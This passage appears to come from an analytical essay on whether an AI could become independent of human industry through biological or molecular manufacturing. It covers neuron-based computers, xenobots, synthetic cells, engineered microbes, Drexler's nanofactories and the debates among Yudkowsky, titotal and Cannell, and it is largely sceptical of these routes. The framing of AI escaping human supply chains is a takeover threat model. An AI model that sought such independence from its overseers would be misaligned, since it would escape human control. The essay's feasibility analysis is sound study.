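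Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, now sells a computer called the CL1 for about $35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*. In early 2026 the company showed its neurons playing the shooting game *Doom*. A rack of 20 units started up in Singapore in August, according to *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026). The company plans to have up to 1,000 there eventually, according to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*. Reports differ on whether each unit contains 200,000 or 800,000 neurons.

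RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»* reports that every three days technicians feed the neurons sugar, micronutrients and chemicals that keep the acidity steady, while a mixer supplies oxygen, carbon dioxide and nitrogen. Even with this care, the neurons live for six months at most, whereas ordinary AI chips typically last for years. Kagan and colleagues found no dividing cells in their human cultures, so the neurons don't replace themselves, and someone has to grow new ones from stem cells.

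The energy savings are also smaller than the publicity suggests. The company's chief executive has said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, but the company puts each unit's consumption at about 25 watts. The calculator claim makes sense only for the neurons themselves. A human brain runs about 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, so 200,000 neurons would use

20 × 200,000 / 86,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00005 watts

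Nearly all of the 25 watts must therefore go to life support and electronics. A CL1 uses more power than a human brain, which has about 430,000 times as many neurons. In a larger culture, more neurons could share the same equipment, but thick tissue would need something like blood vessels to carry oxygen to the cells inside.

The CL1 would make an AI more dependent on industry, because it still needs a chip from a fab and also needs stem cells, sterile food, bottled gases and technicians. According to TechSpot, the company isn't offering it as a direct replacement for ordinary servers. The company's partners in Singapore hope to use it to study diseases of the nervous system and test drugs.

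### What cells gain and lose

| | AI chip | Neurons on a chip | Free-living bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over a billion cycles a second | A few hundred signals a second per neuron at most | Minutes to switch on a gene and make the protein |
| Changing what it does | Load new software | Train each culture | Change its genes |
| Copying what it has learned | Exact copies over a network | No known method | Only what is in its genes |
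| Repair | Can sometimes work around a fault | Cells renew their parts, but nothing replaces dead neurons | Repairs its DNA and renews its parts |
| Making another | Needs a fab and its suppliers | Needs technicians, stem cells and a fab | Divides, in 20 minutes at best |
| Working life | Years, perhaps decades | Up to six months | No fixed limit for the line of descent |

Neurons lack the two properties that an AI would most want from biology. They don't multiply, and they can't live on common materials without help. Bacteria do both but compute very little. Animals can think and reproduce, but each offspring has to grow a whole new body and brain and learn from the beginning. So an AI couldn't get a computer that copies itself just by replacing silicon with cells.

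### Xenobots and synthetic cells

Xenobots, the robots made of frog cells, come closer to reproducing. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman et al., 2021) describes how they do it. Each robot was a ball of about 3,000 cells, covered with tiny beating hairs that made it swim. When the researchers put several robots in a dish with tens of thousands of loose frog stem cells, the robots pushed the cells into piles as they moved. The cells in each pile stuck together, and within days the piles that were large enough grew hairs and began to swim.

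When the parents were round, replication soon stopped. A computer program searched through simulated body shapes and found that a C shape gathered cells better. C-shaped parents led to four generations of offspring before replication stopped. But the offspring were round, because nothing passed the C shape on to them. Von Neumann's machine avoids this problem by passing on a copy of its instruction tape.

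The researchers also had to supply fresh stem cells from frog embryos for every generation. Frogs had therefore done nearly all the manufacturing, much as other people's factories had for the Cornell robot. The experiment shows that moving cells can assemble more cells like themselves into a working body, but not that a robot can live on simple chemicals.

Other researchers are trying to make a cell from purified molecules, whereas the makers of the minimal cell started from a living one. In 2020 Sebastian Maerkl's group in Lausanne reported a mixture that kept remaking several of its own proteins for more than a day. In 2024 Christophe Danelon's group reported enclosing DNA in fatty bubbles. The DNA encoded the proteins needed to copy it, and it evolved over repeated rounds of copying. In both cases the researchers supplied the ribosomes, much as a lunar factory would need to be supplied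 with microchips, although ribosomes can come from any living bacterium.

Ordinary microbes with added genes are much closer to the manufacturing that Cotra has in mind. Bacteria and yeast already make insulin for drug companies, and they multiply by themselves in the tank. People still have to build and sterilise the tank, supply the food and purify the product. The microbes also evolve. Making insulin doesn't benefit a bacterium, so a mutant that stops making it can grow faster and take over. Companies therefore regularly start again from frozen stocks, and an AI without people would have to do the same.

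Microbes that did most of a population's chemistry could replace many chemical plants, but they would not replace a chip factory. No known organism makes the pure silicon crystals that chips need, although some algae build intricate shells from silica, a silicon compound.

### The case for machines better than cells

The American engineer Eric Drexler wanted to go beyond what cells can make. In 1981 he suggested using designed proteins to hold molecules in exact positions while they reacted. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described an "assembler", a molecular machine that could build many products, including a copy of itself. Later designs relied on diamondoid, a group of stiff carbon structures similar to diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a proposed factory that might fit on a desk and would make its products mainly from simple molecules such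 as natural gas or acetylene. The factory would need far fewer kinds of material, but it would still need electricity and cooling from outside.

Yudkowsky points to algae as proof that a solar-powered factory can be microscopic and copy itself. He thinks a superintelligence could use ribosomes to build a first generation of stronger machines, and eventually "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and the elements in air. In a reply to *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, he argues that evolution never produced such machines because natural selection can reach a design only through small changes that each help at the time, whereas an engineer can change many parts at once.

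That answer explains why better machines might exist without our having seen any. It gives no evidence that a particular one would work.

Yudkowsky was replying to a post by a physicist who writes as titotal, which disputes his chemistry. Strong covalent bonds join the amino acids of a protein into a chain, and mostly weaker bonds keep the chain folded. Yudkowsky had repeatedly written that van der Waals forces, which are weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, hold proteins together where covalent bonds could have done so. He replied to titotal that bone breaks along its weak points, however strong the crystals in it are. Titotal is right about the bonds, but Yudkowsky's point about strength is partly right, since heat can unfold a protein without breaking its chain.

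But weak bonds are useful to a cell. They let an enzyme hold a molecule lightly, help it react and then let it go. *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley, who debated Drexler in 2003, as thinking that any machine for controlling reactions this closely would have to resemble an enzyme. Smalley also argued that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make materials such as crystalline silicon or steel. Drexler answered that enzymes can also work in other liquids and that his assemblers were not what Smalley described.

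### What happened when people tried

Freitas and Merkle, who wrote the survey of self-replicating machines, also led the Nanofactory Collaboration's attempt to make Drexler's idea practical. According to titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the collaboration planned to place atoms on a diamond surface, then build complex structures, then run many tools at once. It hoped to finish these steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

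One of its studies simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on diamond. The tool had to bond to the pair, press it against the surface, then pull away without it. Titotal compares this to laying bricks with a hand that has to be glued to each brick. The bonds holding the pair to the diamond took less energy to break than those holding it to the tool. In the simulations, the better of two versions of the tool left the pair behind only one time in five. A later study found that it succeeded every time, a result titotal doubts. Two of the tools could also fuse if they touched.

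Only one team in the collaboration, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, did experiments. The group gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface was too hard to image for the researchers to tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. They switched to silicon and flipped atoms back and forth with the tip of a probe. Titotal found hardly any work on the diamond approach after 2013.

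Titotal guesses that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the present pace of research, if it is possible in practice. AI could speed this up, but accurate simulations of molecules can take days or weeks, and someone has to prepare samples and find out why experiments failed. Titotal considers mainly the next decade and assumes no explosive growth in AI's abilities. One reader objected that this leaves out the superintelligence Yudkowsky worries about, and another thought a patient AI could tolerate even months of simulation. These are fair objections to using 60 years as a forecast of how long an AI would need, but the failed experiments are still evidence against any claim that the first steps are easy.

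Titotal finds machines made of DNA and protein more promising than machines made of diamond, since cells already supply working parts. Drexler also proposed starting with proteins, but the two disagree about whether that would lead to diamond machines.

### Whether cells are already near the limit

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell, who helped build a company that rents out GPUs, argues that cells copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the least energy physically possible, so even a superintelligence could not design a much more efficient replicator.

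Cells use energy fairly efficiently for some of their work. Christopher Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that cells use only about ten times the theoretical minimum energy when they join amino acids into proteins. But cells are much less efficient at collecting sunlight. Crops typically store about one percent of the energy that falls on them, while a good solar panel turns more than 20 percent into electricity. The panel's real advantage is somewhat smaller than this difference, because the plant's energy is already stored in chemicals and the panel's electricity is not. Even so, machines have room to improve on living things.

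Cannell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how efficiently the brain uses energy. Yudkowsky estimated that it uses about half a million times the minimum energy for its computations, partly because neurons have to pump so many charged atoms across their membranes. Cannell objects that this minimum is for a simple operation on one bit, while a connection between neurons does something more like multiplication. Sending signals across the brain also takes energy. Cannell (2023) rewrote part of the argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* after a critic disputed his account of efficiency. His claim covers conventional computing, not more exotic kinds such as computers that avoid erasing information.

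Even if Cannell is right about energy, his limit doesn't cap speed, strength or size. One reader of his post pointed out that an AI could make up for inefficient hardware by using the output of a whole power station. Another noted that a jet may use more energy per mile than a bird but flies faster and carries passengers.

To leave the industrial chain, an AI would not need replicators more efficient than cells, because even replicators that multiplied only as fast as algae would grow far faster than Binder's automated economy. But they would also have to make computers that the AI could run on, which algae don't do. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler worked out how molecular computers might calculate with sliding rods, but nobody has built one.
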